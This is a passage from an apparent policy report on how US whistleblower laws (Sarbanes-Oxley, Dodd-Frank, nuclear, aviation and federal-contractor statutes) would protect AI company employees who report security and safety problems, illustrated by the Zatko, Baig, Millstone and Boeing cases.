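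Zatko's central security complaint, as he later told senators, was that Twitter did not know what data it had or where it kept it, so it could not protect the data and had to give employees too much access to too many systems. CyberScoop's *Former WhatsApp security manager sues company for privacy violations, professional retaliation* quotes this part of his testimony. Some outside evidence supports him. In August 2022 a jury convicted a former Twitter employee of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia, after he had looked up the account details of the kingdom's critics. But he did so in 2014 and 2015, so the verdict is weak evidence about Twitter's controls when Zatko left.

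Zatko also said that Twitter had broken a settlement with the FTC. The settlement required Twitter to run a comprehensive security programme for ten years and have an independent auditor assess it every other year, according to ASIS International. The FTC had already caught Twitter breaking the settlement in another way, and in May 2022 the company agreed to pay $150 million for targeting advertisements with phone numbers and email addresses that users had supplied for security.

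Twitter said it had dismissed Zatko for ineffective leadership and poor performance. In a statement to CNN (2022), it called his account "a false narrative" that was "riddled with inconsistencies and inaccuracies", and complained about its "opportunistic timing". Elon Musk was then trying to get out of his agreement to buy Twitter for $44 billion, and the allegations were useful to him. Zatko's lawyers said he had begun preparing the disclosure before Musk became involved.

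His lawyers had made a copy of the disclosure with extra redactions for Congress, and a Democratic congressional aide gave the disclosure to CNN, which published its story on 23 August. An engineer who sends lawmakers the details of an unrepaired flaw risks a similar leak.

### A settlement that let him testify

Zatko had settled his dispute with Twitter in June 2022, shortly before the disclosure. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Twitter agreed to pay him about $7 million, mostly for lost pay. In return, he promised not to speak publicly about his time there or criticise the company, except in whistleblower complaints to the government and in congressional hearings.

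Twitter could hardly have refused the first exception, since SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids contracts that impede reports to the agency. No equivalent rule required it to let him testify voluntarily before Congress. A departing AI researcher could ask for the same wording, though few would have as much bargaining power as a former executive.

He used the exception on 13 September 2022, when he testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee. He said he found "10 years of overdue critical security issues" when he arrived, repeatedly told the company's most senior people, and went to the government only after they ignored him. He accused Twitter's leaders of "duping regulators and lying to users and investors". Agrawal declined to appear. Senator Chuck Grassley said Twitter feared that Agrawal's testimony would harm its lawsuit against Musk.

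The disclosure had little visible effect on Twitter's security. A Delaware judge let Musk add the allegations to his case, but Musk bought the company in October 2022 at the original price. No regulator has publicly penalised Twitter over what Zatko reported. Zatko's career recovered, and he later worked for the US government's cybersecurity agency and then for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Because he had settled, no court decided whether Twitter had dismissed him for his warnings.

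### How securities law protects a security report

If Zatko had sued, he would probably have relied on section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, a breach of any SEC rule, or a breach of another federal law on shareholder fraud. It covers reports to a federal agency, a supervisor, someone else at the company with authority to investigate, or any member or committee of Congress, which few laws covering private employees mention so clearly.

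Section 806's list of subjects doesn't include poor security or breaking an FTC settlement, so the employee has to connect the flaw to something the company told its investors, or failed to tell them. If an engineer tells her manager only that 2,000 people can read customers' messages, Section 806 probably doesn't protect her. It probably does if she adds that the company's annual report says only a small team can read them. Zatko's lawyers seem to have understood this, because they put their allegations to the SEC under the heading "Legal Violations and Deceit".

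Security problems have been easier to connect to securities law since December 2023, when new SEC rules on cybersecurity took effect. A listed company must now generally disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that investors would consider it important. It must also describe each year how it manages cybersecurity risks, so an employee who knows the description is false can report a breach of an SEC rule.

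The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers more money to people who have reported to the SEC. The two laws overlap, and an employee may be able to use both.

| | Sarbanes-Oxley, section 806 | Dodd-Frank |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | A company that has securities registered with the SEC or must file reports with it, plus its consolidated subsidiaries and its contractors | Any employer |
| Who must have received the report | A federal agency, Congress, or a suitable person inside the company | The SEC, before the retaliation |
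| First step | A complaint to the Labor Department within 180 days | A lawsuit in federal court, usually within three to six years |
| Proof | The report was a contributing factor | Usually, that the employer would not have acted without the report |
| Back pay | Once, with interest | Twice, with interest |

The Supreme Court settled how Dodd-Frank applies to the second row in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018). Paul Somers, a vice president at a company that owns data centres, told senior managers that he suspected breaches of securities law. The company dismissed him before he had told the SEC. The justices ruled unanimously that Dodd-Frank did not protect him, because the Act defines a whistleblower as someone who has reported to the SEC. The SEC had argued that the Act also covered employees who reported only to their managers, partly because it wanted employees to feel safe going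 to their managers first.

Zatko first raised his concerns internally, as most companies understandably prefer. Dodd-Frank did not cover his dismissal because he went to the SEC nearly six months afterward. His deadline for a section 806 complaint would have been 18 July 2022, a few weeks after he settled. An employee who expects trouble is better off filing a written tip with the SEC before raising concerns with managers.

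Dodd-Frank also set up the SEC's awards for tipsters, which are available only if the penalties exceed $1 million. Senior executives, and staff whose main job is compliance, often cannot claim an award for what they learned through the company's own investigations unless they first report it internally and wait 120 days. This restriction could apply to a head of security. Tipsters can claim an award without having lost a job, but they get nothing for reporting even a dangerous flaw if it leads to no SEC penalty.

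Sarbanes-Oxley also makes some retaliation a crime. Under a section that Gitau and colleagues describe, anyone who retaliates against a person for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offence can go to prison for up to ten years. They note that this section does not cover reports to Congress.

### Baig's complaints about WhatsApp

Baig joined Meta in September 2021. He alleges in his lawsuit that a security exercise soon afterward showed that about 1,500 WhatsApp engineers had unrestricted access to user data and could move or steal it without leaving a trace. He believed this violated a 2020 privacy order the FTC had imposed on the company, then called Facebook. He also alleges that WhatsApp kept no full inventory of its user data and had ten engineers working on security when comparable companies had about 200, and that hackers were taking over about 100,000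 accounts a day.

According to CyberScoop, Baig says his supervisor, who had praised his "extreme focus and clarity" three months earlier, first criticised his performance three days after he raised his concerns. He also says later reviews cited his cybersecurity complaints as a reason for marking him down. In January 2024 he wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and its general counsel, alleging that the central security team had falsified reports.

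That November he sent a tip to the SEC. He also filed a retaliation complaint with OSHA, the Labor Department agency that investigates complaints under section 806. In February 2025, less than two months after he had told Zuckerberg about the tip, Meta told him that it was including him in layoffs for poor performance, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing* (2025). His job ended on 11 April.

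WhatsApp called the lawsuit "a familiar playbook" in which a company dismisses a poor performer, who then makes distorted claims in public. A spokesman said that Baig had never been head of security, that his title was software engineering manager, and that several security specialists ranked above him. Section 806 covers any employee, so his title makes no difference to his legal protection, but it may affect how much weight a jury gives his view of the whole company's security.

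The company also gave reporters two letters from the Labor Department. In February 2025 OSHA wrote that Baig's reports probably did not meet the reasonableness test, and that even if they did, he had not connected them to his treatment. OSHA relied largely on documents Baig had supplied, which showed that Meta had repeatedly raised concerns about his performance or behaviour. A letter in April notified him that OSHA had dismissed his complaint and that he could appeal.

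OSHA found that Baig had not made an initial case of retaliation, but it did not decide whether 1,500 engineers could take user data. WhatsApp therefore overstated the result when it said the investigation had cleared it of wrongdoing. OSHA's decision also does not bind a court, because section 806 lets an employee start again before a federal judge if the Labor Department has issued no final decision within 180 days. Baig sued Meta, Zuckerberg and four other executives in California on 8 September 2025.

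### Four versions of the same complaint

Judge Laurel Beeler dismissed the suit on 23 March 2026 but allowed Baig to try again. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader’s Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026) reports that he had not adequately alleged that he reported breaches of the SEC's cybersecurity disclosure rules, and had not set out the elements of securities or wire fraud. The suit rested partly on possible breaches of the FTC order, according to the Daily Journal's *Former WhatsApp cybersecurity chief's whistleblower suit dismissed* (2026), but section 806 does not cover those.

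The judge also rejected an argument based on internal accounting controls, the checks that listed companies must keep on their finances. *Meta Ends WhatsApp Security Head's Retaliation Suit For Now* (Gina Kim, 2026) reports that the judge found Baig's security reports unrelated to these controls. In July 2024, a New York judge had similarly ruled that accounting controls did not include cybersecurity, in the SEC's case against SolarWinds, a software company that Russian hackers had used to get into its customers' systems. He let the SEC pursue a claim that SolarWinds had misled investors with a statement about its security practices, but the SEC dropped the case in November 2025.

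Baig did better with later versions of his complaint. By September 2026 the judge had accepted that some of his reports could count as protected, because he had plausibly alleged that they concerned breaches of SEC rules (Berg, 2026, *Meta Trims But Can't End Cybersecurity Pro's Retaliation Suit*). In October Meta asked the court to end the case permanently, arguing that Baig still had not shown that the managers accused of retaliating knew about his protected reports (Eslinger, 2026, *Meta Wants Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Suit Axed For Good*).

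The court disagreed on 27 November. It ruled that Meta and three executives must face the claim because Baig plausibly alleged that they knew or suspected he had accused Meta of misleading investors about its privacy programme (Eslinger, 2026, *Meta Must Face Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Retaliation Suit*). The ruling means only that his allegations would support a claim if true. Nobody has yet tested his evidence, almost 15 months after he sued.

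Under *Murray v. UBS*, the 2024 Supreme Court ruling on the contributing-factor test, he does not have to prove that any executive meant to punish him, which will help him if the case reaches a jury. He still has to show that someone involved in the decision knew or suspected he had made a protected report.

The timing may be Baig's biggest problem. His most striking evidence comes from 2022, when his supervisor's opinion of him changed within days of his first warnings, but those warnings were mainly about user data and the FTC order. If a court finds that only his later reports were about investors, Meta can argue that his bad reviews began before he did anything that section 806 protects. Baig would then need to show that the later reports still contributed to the decision in February 2025. The short time between his message to Zuckerberg and that decision supports him.

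Whatever the verdict, an AI engineer who thinks her company's security contradicts what it has told investors should say so in her first written warning and quote the statement. The federal appeals court that covers California does not require her to cite a section of the law, but her complaint must resemble a claim of fraud. California's section 1102.5 may also cover reports of any breach of federal law, not only fraud.

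### Subsidiaries and contractors

Sarbanes-Oxley covers WhatsApp's staff even though WhatsApp itself is not publicly traded. Such coverage was once in doubt. According to Gitau and colleagues, the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower complaints under the act, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of a listed company. In 2010, Congress amended section 806 of the act to cover subsidiaries whose finances appear in the parent's accounts.

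The Supreme Court extended the law to contractors' employees in *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014). Jackie Lawson and Jonathan Zang worked for private companies that managed the Fidelity mutual funds. The funds filed reports with the SEC but had no employees of their own, so a law covering only a listed company's own staff would have protected nobody who saw fraud at the funds. The court ruled 6–3 for Lawson and Zang. In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned that the ruling could let a babysitter sue a parent who worked for a listed company.

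Lower courts have since kept the ruling narrower than she feared. In *Gibney v. Evolution Marketing Research* (2014), a federal judge in Pennsylvania refused to protect an employee who said that his private employer was overcharging the drug company Merck, because he had not accused Merck of defrauding its shareholders. A security tester at a private firm that Microsoft hired would therefore have a good claim if she reported that Microsoft was misleading its investors about a flaw, but a poor one if she reported that her own firm had faked the tests.

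### Which AI developers' staff have this protection

Section 806 protected American employees of Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and of Microsoft, Meta and Amazon long before the current dispute over AI safety, because all four companies are publicly listed. It generally does not cover staff abroad. In *Garvey v. Administrative Review Board* (2022), a federal appeals court refused to apply it to a Morgan Stanley lawyer in Hong Kong, which suggests that it may not protect DeepMind's researchers in London either.

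Coverage is changing at newer companies. Anthropic's results for the third quarter of 2026 came from a securities filing of 2 November, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The type of filing shows whether section 806 applies to its staff. A quarterly report, known as a Form 10-Q, would mean that it does, because only companies that already have to report to the SEC file one. A company that has only applied to sell shares is not covered until the SEC declares its application effective. Employees can check the type of filing in EDGAR, the SEC's free online database.

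SpaceX, which owns xAI, had also been preparing to sell shares to the public. Once SpaceX has to file reports, xAI's staff are protected in the same way as WhatsApp's. That protection would come too late for Devin Kim, the engineer who says xAI dismissed him for his safety warnings, because the company was private when he lost his job in September 2025.

OpenAI's shares do not trade on an exchange, so the three safety researchers it dismissed in October 2026 probably cannot use section 806. They could argue that OpenAI is a contractor of Microsoft, which is listed, but their concerns were unrelated to Microsoft's shareholders.

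Dodd-Frank can also protect employees of private companies, because fraud rules apply to private sales of shares, which AI companies have used to raise large sums. If an OpenAI engineer believes that her company misled investors in a funding round about who could copy its model weights, she can report it to the SEC, and the company cannot lawfully punish her for the tip. But Dodd-Frank would probably not protect her if she told only a senator. Section 806 covers letters to Congress but would not apply to her employer.

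Listing would change that. It would also require the company to publish much more about its security, giving staff more statements to compare with what they see at work.

### A flaw that investors already know about

Suppose a listed AI developer writes in its annual report that several hundred employees can copy the weights of its best model, that it might not detect a theft, and that a theft could seriously damage its business. A year later, an engineer reads that paragraph and finds that the company has fixed nothing. She writes to a senator, and the company dismisses her.

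Section 806 probably does not protect her. The company told investors the truth, so she has no fraud to report. The SEC's cybersecurity rules require companies to describe how they manage risks, but not to manage them well. Investors who dislike the risk can sell their shares, but securities law is not designed to protect the people a stolen model might harm, who cannot avoid the risk that way.

Her claim could succeed if the facts were slightly different. If the report said only that a theft "could" happen when the company knew that one already had, the warning might be misleading. A federal appeals court in California accepted a similar argument in 2021, when it let shareholders sue Alphabet. Google had discovered a privacy bug in its social network, Google+, but Alphabet's later reports to investors repeated earlier risk warnings without mentioning the bug. She might also rely on a specific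 promise elsewhere, such as a statement to investors that the company would restrict access by June. A general claim that it "takes security seriously" would not be enough, because courts usually treat such phrases as too vague to mislead anyone.

Without facts like these, she would have to rely on other laws, such as California's, which could apply if the company's published safety framework promised tighter controls. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover her letter if Congress passed it, because coverage under the bill depends on whether someone could take the model, not on what the company told its shareholders.

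## Nuclear power and aviation: laws for people who report safety problems

Federal law protects workers at nuclear plants and aircraft factories who report safety problems, whether or not the problems relate to anything their employer told investors. Both industries also have a regulator that licenses companies, employs engineers and enforces detailed safety rules, so someone outside the company can check a worker's report. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would copy its complaint procedure from aviation, but AI has no such regulator.

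### Section 211

Congress first protected nuclear whistleblowers in November 1978, less than five months before the Three Mile Island accident. The Senate report, reproduced in the Department of Labor's *Legislative History of the Energy Reorganization Act*, describes protection for employees who believe their employer punished them for testifying, giving evidence or bringing a lawsuit under nuclear law. This left unclear whether the law covered workers who had told only a supervisor, and in 1984 a federal appeals court ruled that it did not cover purely internal reports. Congress extended protection to internal reports in 1992, when it also renumbered the provision as section 211 and adopted the contributing-factor test.

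Section 211 now protects workers who tell their employer about a suspected breach of nuclear law, refuse to take part in one after pointing it out, or testify before Congress, according to OSHA's *Energy Reorganization Act (ERA)*. It covers employees of power companies and their contractors and, since 2005, staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants. The section lists testimony to Congress but not letters, so a technician who wrote to a senator would have to rely on a broader clause about other actions that serve the law's purposes.

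A nuclear worker who faces retaliation has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department, twice as long as an airline mechanic, and can go to federal court if the department has not decided within a year. Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act also bars the Nuclear Regulatory Commission from delaying action on a substantial hazard because the worker's case is unfinished.

The NRC can punish the company separately. Its employee protection rule, 10 CFR 50.7, treats retaliation as a breach of nuclear regulations. The penalties include fines and the loss of an operating licence (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011). The NRC can also fine contractors, and it sometimes acts against individual managers. *Nuclear Employer Alert*, a law-firm newsletter, reports that the NRC cited a vice president at the St. Lucie plant in Florida who had cancelled a contract worker's assignment partly because the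 worker had recorded a safety concern.

The same rule bans employment agreements and settlements that would discourage workers from reporting safety concerns. Employers can still discipline a whistleblower for legitimate reasons.

### What happened at Millstone

The best-known test of these powers took place at Millstone, a three-reactor plant in Waterford, Connecticut. *Nuclear Warriors*, Time's cover story from March 1996, reports that George Galatis, a senior engineer at the plant's owner, Northeast Utilities, found that Millstone's oldest reactor was breaking the terms of its licence when it refuelled. He raised the problem with a colleague in March 1992.

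*The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes how workers at the plant often moved used fuel to a storage pool before it had cooled in the reactor for the 150 hours the licence required. The plant's safety studies assumed that only part of the fuel would go into the pool at once, but workers usually moved all of it. These practices could produce more heat than the pool's cooling system was designed to handle.

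Galatis pressed the company for a long time before he went to the NRC, and he said the company harassed him for it. According to Lochbaum, the NRC already knew about the refuelling and tolerated it until its own inspector general identified the violations. Lochbaum worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group often critical of the nuclear industry.

The clearest official findings of retaliation concern other engineers. In November 1993, Northeast reorganised its engineering staff and demoted two supervisors, whose names the NRC (1999) removed from its published review. One had concluded that a valve would leak because it had gone 22 years without maintenance. His managers disagreed, relying partly on information from a law firm. About three years after the dispute began, an outside company tested the valve and found it unreliable, and the plant's staff voted 17 to 1 for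 his view. The other had questioned the condition of pumps and heat exchangers. The company took a valve-testing programme away from him days after he complained that it was short of money and staff. The reviewers decided that safety reports had contributed to both demotions.

The reviewers had to infer this from circumstances, as investigators usually do. In their main document, the NRC's *Report of Review* (1999), they tried to define a contributing factor. A safety report had to have more than a negligible influence on the company's action, but it could count even if the company would have acted without it. The Second Circuit adopted a similar reading in Trevor Murray's case 26 years later.

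Between 1993 and the end of 1997, the NRC fined Northeast three times for retaliating against employees. In December 1997 it also imposed a much larger fine of $2.1 million, the largest penalty it had ever proposed, for other violations: $1 million for failing to correct known problems, $500,000 for poor engineering, $500,000 for breaking technical conditions of the licence and $100,000 for lapses in quality assurance (NRC, 1997). But the NRC's *EA-96-034* (1997), the letter announcing the fine, also blamed managers who had not encouraged workers to report problems or acted on their reports.

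The fines probably mattered less than the NRC's power to keep the reactors shut. All three had stopped by early 1996 and needed the agency's approval to restart. In October 1996, the NRC's *EA-96-439* (1996) also required Northeast, before any restart, to produce a plan for handling safety concerns without retaliation and pay an independent organisation to oversee it. The overseers had free access to the site, surveyed employees, and sent their findings to the NRC and the company at the same time. They could also pass a worker's concern to the NRC if she did not want to raise it herself.

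The order cited Northeast's own studies, which had found since 1991 that managers tended to punish people who raised concerns. It also noted that the NRC had received an average of 42 allegations a year about Millstone, a sign that employees did not trust the company's internal channels. A regulator that hears from workers at every plant can see such a pattern more easily than a court that hears one case at a time.

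The overseers, Little Harbor Consultants, did not stop all retaliation. Two contract workers lost their jobs in 1997 after criticising a valve manual, and the NRC proposed an $88,000 fine in March 1999. But Little Harbor investigated the case, and both it and Northeast agreed that the company had punished the workers for raising concerns (NRC (1999)).

The NRC lifted the oversight order in early 1999. That April it cited Northeast for retaliating against three employees in 1993 and 1995, but did not fine the company because it had since improved. The NRC (1999) also cited a former vice president and reprimanded four other managers. It did not find enough evidence that three dismissals in 1996 were retaliation. The citations came more than five years after the first demotions, a long wait for the engineers. The shutdown cost the company far more than any fine. Lochbaum writes that repairs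 cost more than $100 million and that Northeast came close to bankruptcy. Two reactors eventually restarted, but the oldest never did.

Lochbaum credits the NRC with a lasting improvement at Millstone, and says that the plant's later safety problems had ordinary causes such as poor maintenance. He contrasts it with the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where employees reported problems and managers left them unfixed. In 2002, workers found that leaking coolant had eaten through nearly six inches of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving about a quarter of an inch of metal. As far as anyone knows, the two OpenAI employees who warned executives about weak monitoring were in a similar position, because the company did not punish them but went ahead with the tests. A law against retaliation would not have prevented the tests, but a regulator could have ordered OpenAI to stop them.

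### Aviation and the 737 MAX

Airline workers got their own statute, usually called AIR21, in April 2000. It protected employees of airlines and airline contractors who told their employer or the federal government about suspected violations of aviation safety rules. It did not name aircraft manufacturers, so a Boeing employee had to argue that Boeing was an airline's contractor.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft then crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Months before the first crash, Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that built both planes, had asked the head of the 737 programme to halt production because he thought exhausted workers were making too many mistakes. Investigators blamed the crashes mainly on flight-control software, a different danger from the one Pierson raised, but his warning was a reminder that manufacturers' employees have valuable information.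 In December 2020, Congress extended AIR21 to companies that hold certificates to design or build aircraft, and to their contractors and suppliers.

John Barnett's case shows how slowly AIR21 can work. Barnett was a quality manager at Boeing's 787 factory in North Charleston, South Carolina. He said managers pressed him to overlook defects, including sharp metal shavings near wiring, and punished him when he refused. He filed an AIR21 complaint in January 2017 and retired soon afterward. That year the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) confirmed part of what he had reported, finding that Boeing had lost track of dozens of defective parts. The Labor Department took nearly four years to reject his retaliation claim, and he appealed to one of the department's judges. In March 2024, more than seven years after he filed, he died by suicide while in Charleston to give evidence. Boeing denied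 retaliating against him and later settled with his family.

The FAA therefore checked Barnett's safety claims in months, while the question of how Boeing had treated him was still open when he died. AIR21 does not let an employee move a delayed case to federal court. The AI bill would allow this after 180 days, and under that rule Barnett could have sued in July 2017.

### How complaints end

OSHA investigates retaliation complaints for the Labor Department under 25 federal laws, including these two and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. OSHA publishes the results by statute. The table shows how cases ended in the six fiscal years from 2018 to 2023, with percentages calculated from its counts:

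| Outcome | Aviation (484 cases) | Nuclear (159) | Sarbanes-Oxley (803) | All laws (19,003) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upheld by OSHA | 3% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Settled | 17% | 27% | 19% | 24% |
| Dismissed | 68% | 57% | 58% | 57% |
| Withdrawn | 12% | 11% | 10% | 16% |
| Moved to federal court | 0% | 4% | 11% | 2% |

In fiscal 2023, OSHA finished 3,649 whistleblower cases. It upheld 23 and dismissed 2,154, while 868 were settled, 562 were withdrawn and 42 moved to court. It upheld two of the 66 aviation cases and none of the 16 nuclear ones.

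Formal findings for the worker are very rare under all of these laws, including those that use the contributing-factor test. The figures do not mean that 99 percent of whistleblowers lose, however. A settlement can be a good result for a worker, though the table gives no amounts. Employees can also appeal a dismissal, and Attaullah Baig's lawsuit against Meta survived after OSHA had rejected his complaint. Many of the complaints are probably weak as well.

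OSHA's budget request for fiscal 2027 gives more recent totals, but not outcomes for each statute. In fiscal 2025 the agency received 14,125 complaints, opened cases on 3,352 and completed 3,245. Many of the complaints that did not become cases belonged with a different agency. The average open case was 151 days old, down from 187 a year earlier, after OSHA set up special teams to clear the oldest ones. AIR21 gives investigators only 60 days, though the average age of open cases does not show how long a typical case takes to complete.

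The same document proposes to move every whistleblower law except the one on workplace safety to a new Office of Civil Rights. An AI law would presumably go there too. According to *Proposed Changes to DOL's Administration of Whistleblower Protections*, a note to employers from the law firm Conn Maciel Carey, 38 of OSHA's 114 whistleblower staff would move with the work. OSHA had 145 such staff in 2023. Nobody yet knows whether the new office would be faster, and its investigators would have to learn about AI while taking on two dozen existing laws.

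If an AI law drew as many complaints as Sarbanes-Oxley, about 130 a year, and OSHA upheld the same share, one or two engineers a year would win a formal finding and perhaps 25 would settle. The right to move to court would therefore be important, particularly for well-paid researchers who can afford lawyers, which makes it more important to fix the bill's uncertain burden of proof in lawsuits. Congress could also give the investigators more money, which would help everyone waiting, including people outside AI.

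### Something to check a report against

Like many whistleblower laws, Section 211 and AIR21 mainly protect reports of rule-breaking. This limit matters less in nuclear power and aviation than it would in AI, because rules cover so much of what those industries do. Galatis could check what happened at the refuelling pool against the reactor's licence. Nuclear plants must also find and correct significant problems promptly, so a company that knowingly leaves a danger uncorrected is usually breaking a rule. The NRC based its largest charge against Northeast on that requirement.

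American AI companies do not need a federal licence to train or release a model. An engineer who discovers that 400 people can copy her company's model weights cannot point to a federal rule that limits the number. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has technical staff and has tested models by agreement with their developers, but it does not license models and cannot fine a company for dismissing an employee. California requires large developers to follow safety frameworks that they write themselves. The European Union comes closest to nuclear regulation because its AI Office can enforce a duty to protect the most capable models, but it leaves retaliation to national law.

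When someone files a retaliation complaint under AIR21, the Labor Department has to notify the FAA, whose engineers can examine the safety problem. The AI bill would not require notice to any technical agency, so an investigator with no background in AI would have to judge whether an engineer's fears were reasonable, with the company's experts arguing the other side.

A technical regulator does not guarantee safety. The NRC tolerated the refuelling at Millstone and considered Davis-Besse one of the safest plants in its region. The FAA left much of the certification of the 737 MAX to Boeing employees. Regulators' staff can also be afraid to speak up. In surveys that Lochbaum cites, the share of NRC employees who thought they could not report a suspected violation without reprisal rose from 8 percent in 2010 to 13 percent in 2015. A new AI regulator would need to protect its own evaluators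 as well as the companies' engineers.

### Are the risks of AI too uncertain?

Some people will object that the nuclear model cannot work for AI because nobody understands the dangers well enough. An engineer can calculate how much heat a storage pool will absorb, but not the chance that an AI model will help someone make a weapon. Expert estimates of the worst risks differ enormously. Rules written now might be obsolete within a year, and inspectors might be unable to tell a sound warning from a false alarm.

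Nuclear regulation also began without good risk estimates. The NRC published its first thorough study of the chance of a reactor accident in 1975, when more than 50 American reactors were already running. In January 1979 it withdrew its support for the study's summary, partly because the figures were much less certain than the summary suggested. The NRC's predecessor had licensed reactors for years under engineering rules, such as requirements for backup cooling, that did not require knowing the odds of an accident.

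Many reports about AI security do not depend on estimates of catastrophe. An inspector with access to the logs could determine whether 400 people can copy a model, whether anyone was monitoring a test, and whether a model left its test environment. A rule that companies must investigate and repair reported security flaws by a deadline would not need an estimate of catastrophe, and it would not go out of date when the next model appeared. At the Millstone nuclear plant, experts disagreed for about three years about whether a valve was safe, and the engineer who raised the question kept his protection throughout.

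The objection is stronger against warnings about models that do not exist yet. When Mikita Balesni argued at OpenAI that companies should avoid designs that nobody can monitor, he was making a prediction that no inspector could have checked. Congress could still protect an engineer who has sound technical reasons for such a warning. But a judge would have no safety standard to consult, and the company could find equally qualified people who disagreed with her.

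## Defence contractors and intelligence agencies

Federal law protects employees of federal contractors who report a serious danger to Congress, even if they cannot show that anyone broke a rule. This makes the law unusually useful in AI, which has nothing like the detailed regulations of the nuclear industry. Several leading AI developers are federal contractors. Intelligence agency staff have a secure way to take classified information to lawmakers, but they cannot go to court if their agency punishes them for using it.

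### What contractors' employees may report

Congress wrote two nearly identical statutes. Section 4701 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* applies to contractors of the Defense Department and NASA, and section 4712 of the U.S. Code's *Title 41—Public Contracts* to those of most other agencies. Both protect employees of contractors, subcontractors and grant recipients who reasonably believe that they have evidence of:

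- gross mismanagement of a federal contract or grant
- a gross waste of federal funds
- an abuse of authority relating to a contract or grant
- a breach of a law, rule or regulation related to a contract or grant
- a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

The wording does not require the danger to be related to a contract or grant, which would have helped Shane Jones at Microsoft, but employers may still argue that Congress intended that requirement. Representative Eric Burlison, describing a bill that repeats the list, spoke of dangers "related to a contract or grant" (Congressional Record, 20 July 2026). A court would normally give the text more weight than one member's summary.

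An employee may take her evidence to a member of Congress, a representative of a congressional committee, an inspector general (an agency's internal watchdog), the Government Accountability Office, the officials who manage the contract, law enforcement or a court. She may also tell someone at her company responsible for handling misconduct. The list does not include journalists or outside evaluators.

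Model theft fits these statutes less well than the proposed AI law, which also covers dangers to national security. Under these statutes, an engineer who thinks a foreign state could copy her company's weights would have to explain how the theft would endanger the public, for example by giving terrorists help with weapons. She might do better to rely on the company's contract. Defence contracts commonly require companies to protect certain sensitive military information to a published standard and to report cyber incidents within 72 hours. The weights of a general-purpose model probably don't count as such information, but if the same lax controls expose both the weights and the protected information, she can report a breach of the contract rules.

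### AI developers with federal contracts

In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft and Amazon sell the government cloud computing on a much larger scale. The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed in early 2026 over limits on the military use of Anthropic's models, so a lawyer for an Anthropic employee would first check which contracts the company still had.

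Neither statute requires the employee to work on the contract, so a safety researcher at OpenAI who has never dealt with the Pentagon is still an employee of a contractor. If OpenAI had punished the two employees who warned executives about weak monitoring, they could have argued that they had reported a specific danger to people responsible for dealing with it.

Devin Kim, who is suing xAI under California law, may also have a federal claim. He says he warned his managers that Grok could help people make biological weapons, and xAI dismissed him two months after the Pentagon announced xAI's award. He has until September 2028 to complain to the Defense Department's inspector general. However, an inspector general need not investigate a complaint that a court has already addressed, so waiting for a ruling in California may be unwise.

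### From the inspector general to a jury

A contractor's employee has three years from the retaliation to complain to the inspector general of the agency involved, compared with the 90 days that the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would probably allow. The inspector general has 180 days to investigate and can take up to 180 more if the employee agrees. The head of the agency then has 30 days to decide whether to order the company to reinstate her, compensate her and pay her legal costs. If the agency refuses, or has issued no order 210 days after her complaint, she can sue in federal court and ask for a jury.

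An engineer who complained on 1 April 2027 could be in court by the end of October, unless she had agreed to an extension. The right to sue matters because the agency judging her complaint is also her employer's customer, and it may want the product she has criticised.

Both statutes apply the contributing-factor test in court as well as before the agency, which the AI bill might not do. Unlike the bill, they do not double back pay, but employees can still win substantial sums. *DOD Contractor Owes $1.2M In Whistleblower Suit, Jury Says* (Dupont, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a Colorado jury found that a defence contractor had violated the defence statute and wrongfully discharged a former employee, who won $1.2 million.

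### The bill to strengthen contractor protections

Senators Gary Peters and Chuck Grassley want to close several gaps with the Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act. The Senate passed it as S. 874 on 29 April 2026 without a recorded vote. The text in the Congressional Record (2026) for that day would make five main changes:

- Former employees would have protection for reports they made before they left.
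- Companies could not punish someone for refusing an order that would break a law, rule or regulation related to a contract.
- Agreements to take disputes to private arbitration would not bind employees who bring these claims. A federal appeals court had enforced such an agreement in 2020.
- Federal officials could no longer order a contractor to retaliate. At present a company can escape liability if an official with the necessary authority gave it no choice.
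- Employees of intelligence contractors, whom the present law leaves out, would have protection.

The new protection for former employees would not have helped William Saunders, who testified after resigning from OpenAI. The clause on refusing orders is also narrower than Peters suggested when he told the Senate it would protect people who refuse to do something "they believe is illegal". The text covers an order that "would require" a breach and, unlike the clause on reports, does not mention reasonable belief. An engineer who refused to connect a model to a military network because she had misread a security rule might not be protected.

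S. 874 also appears to contain a serious drafting mistake. Congress had renumbered part of the defence statute in December 2024, but the bill used the old numbers, so as passed it would have deleted the paragraph that gives defence contractors' employees the contributing-factor test. This may be why the Senate passed a replacement, S. 4631, on 21 May. The House passed its own version, H.R. 5578, which uses the correct number, on 20 July.

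FEDmanager's *Congress Approves Expanded Whistleblower Protections for Federal Contractors* noted that the House version kept the exclusion of intelligence contractors and that the two chambers still had to settle their differences. On 30 November the House debated an amended S. 4631. Members approved it by voice, but its floor manager objected that too few members were present, a routine way to force a recorded vote, and the chair postponed the question (Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026)). No result had come to light by 6 December. If the House passes its amended text, the Senate will have to accept it before 3 January or start again.

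### The White House order on congressional requests

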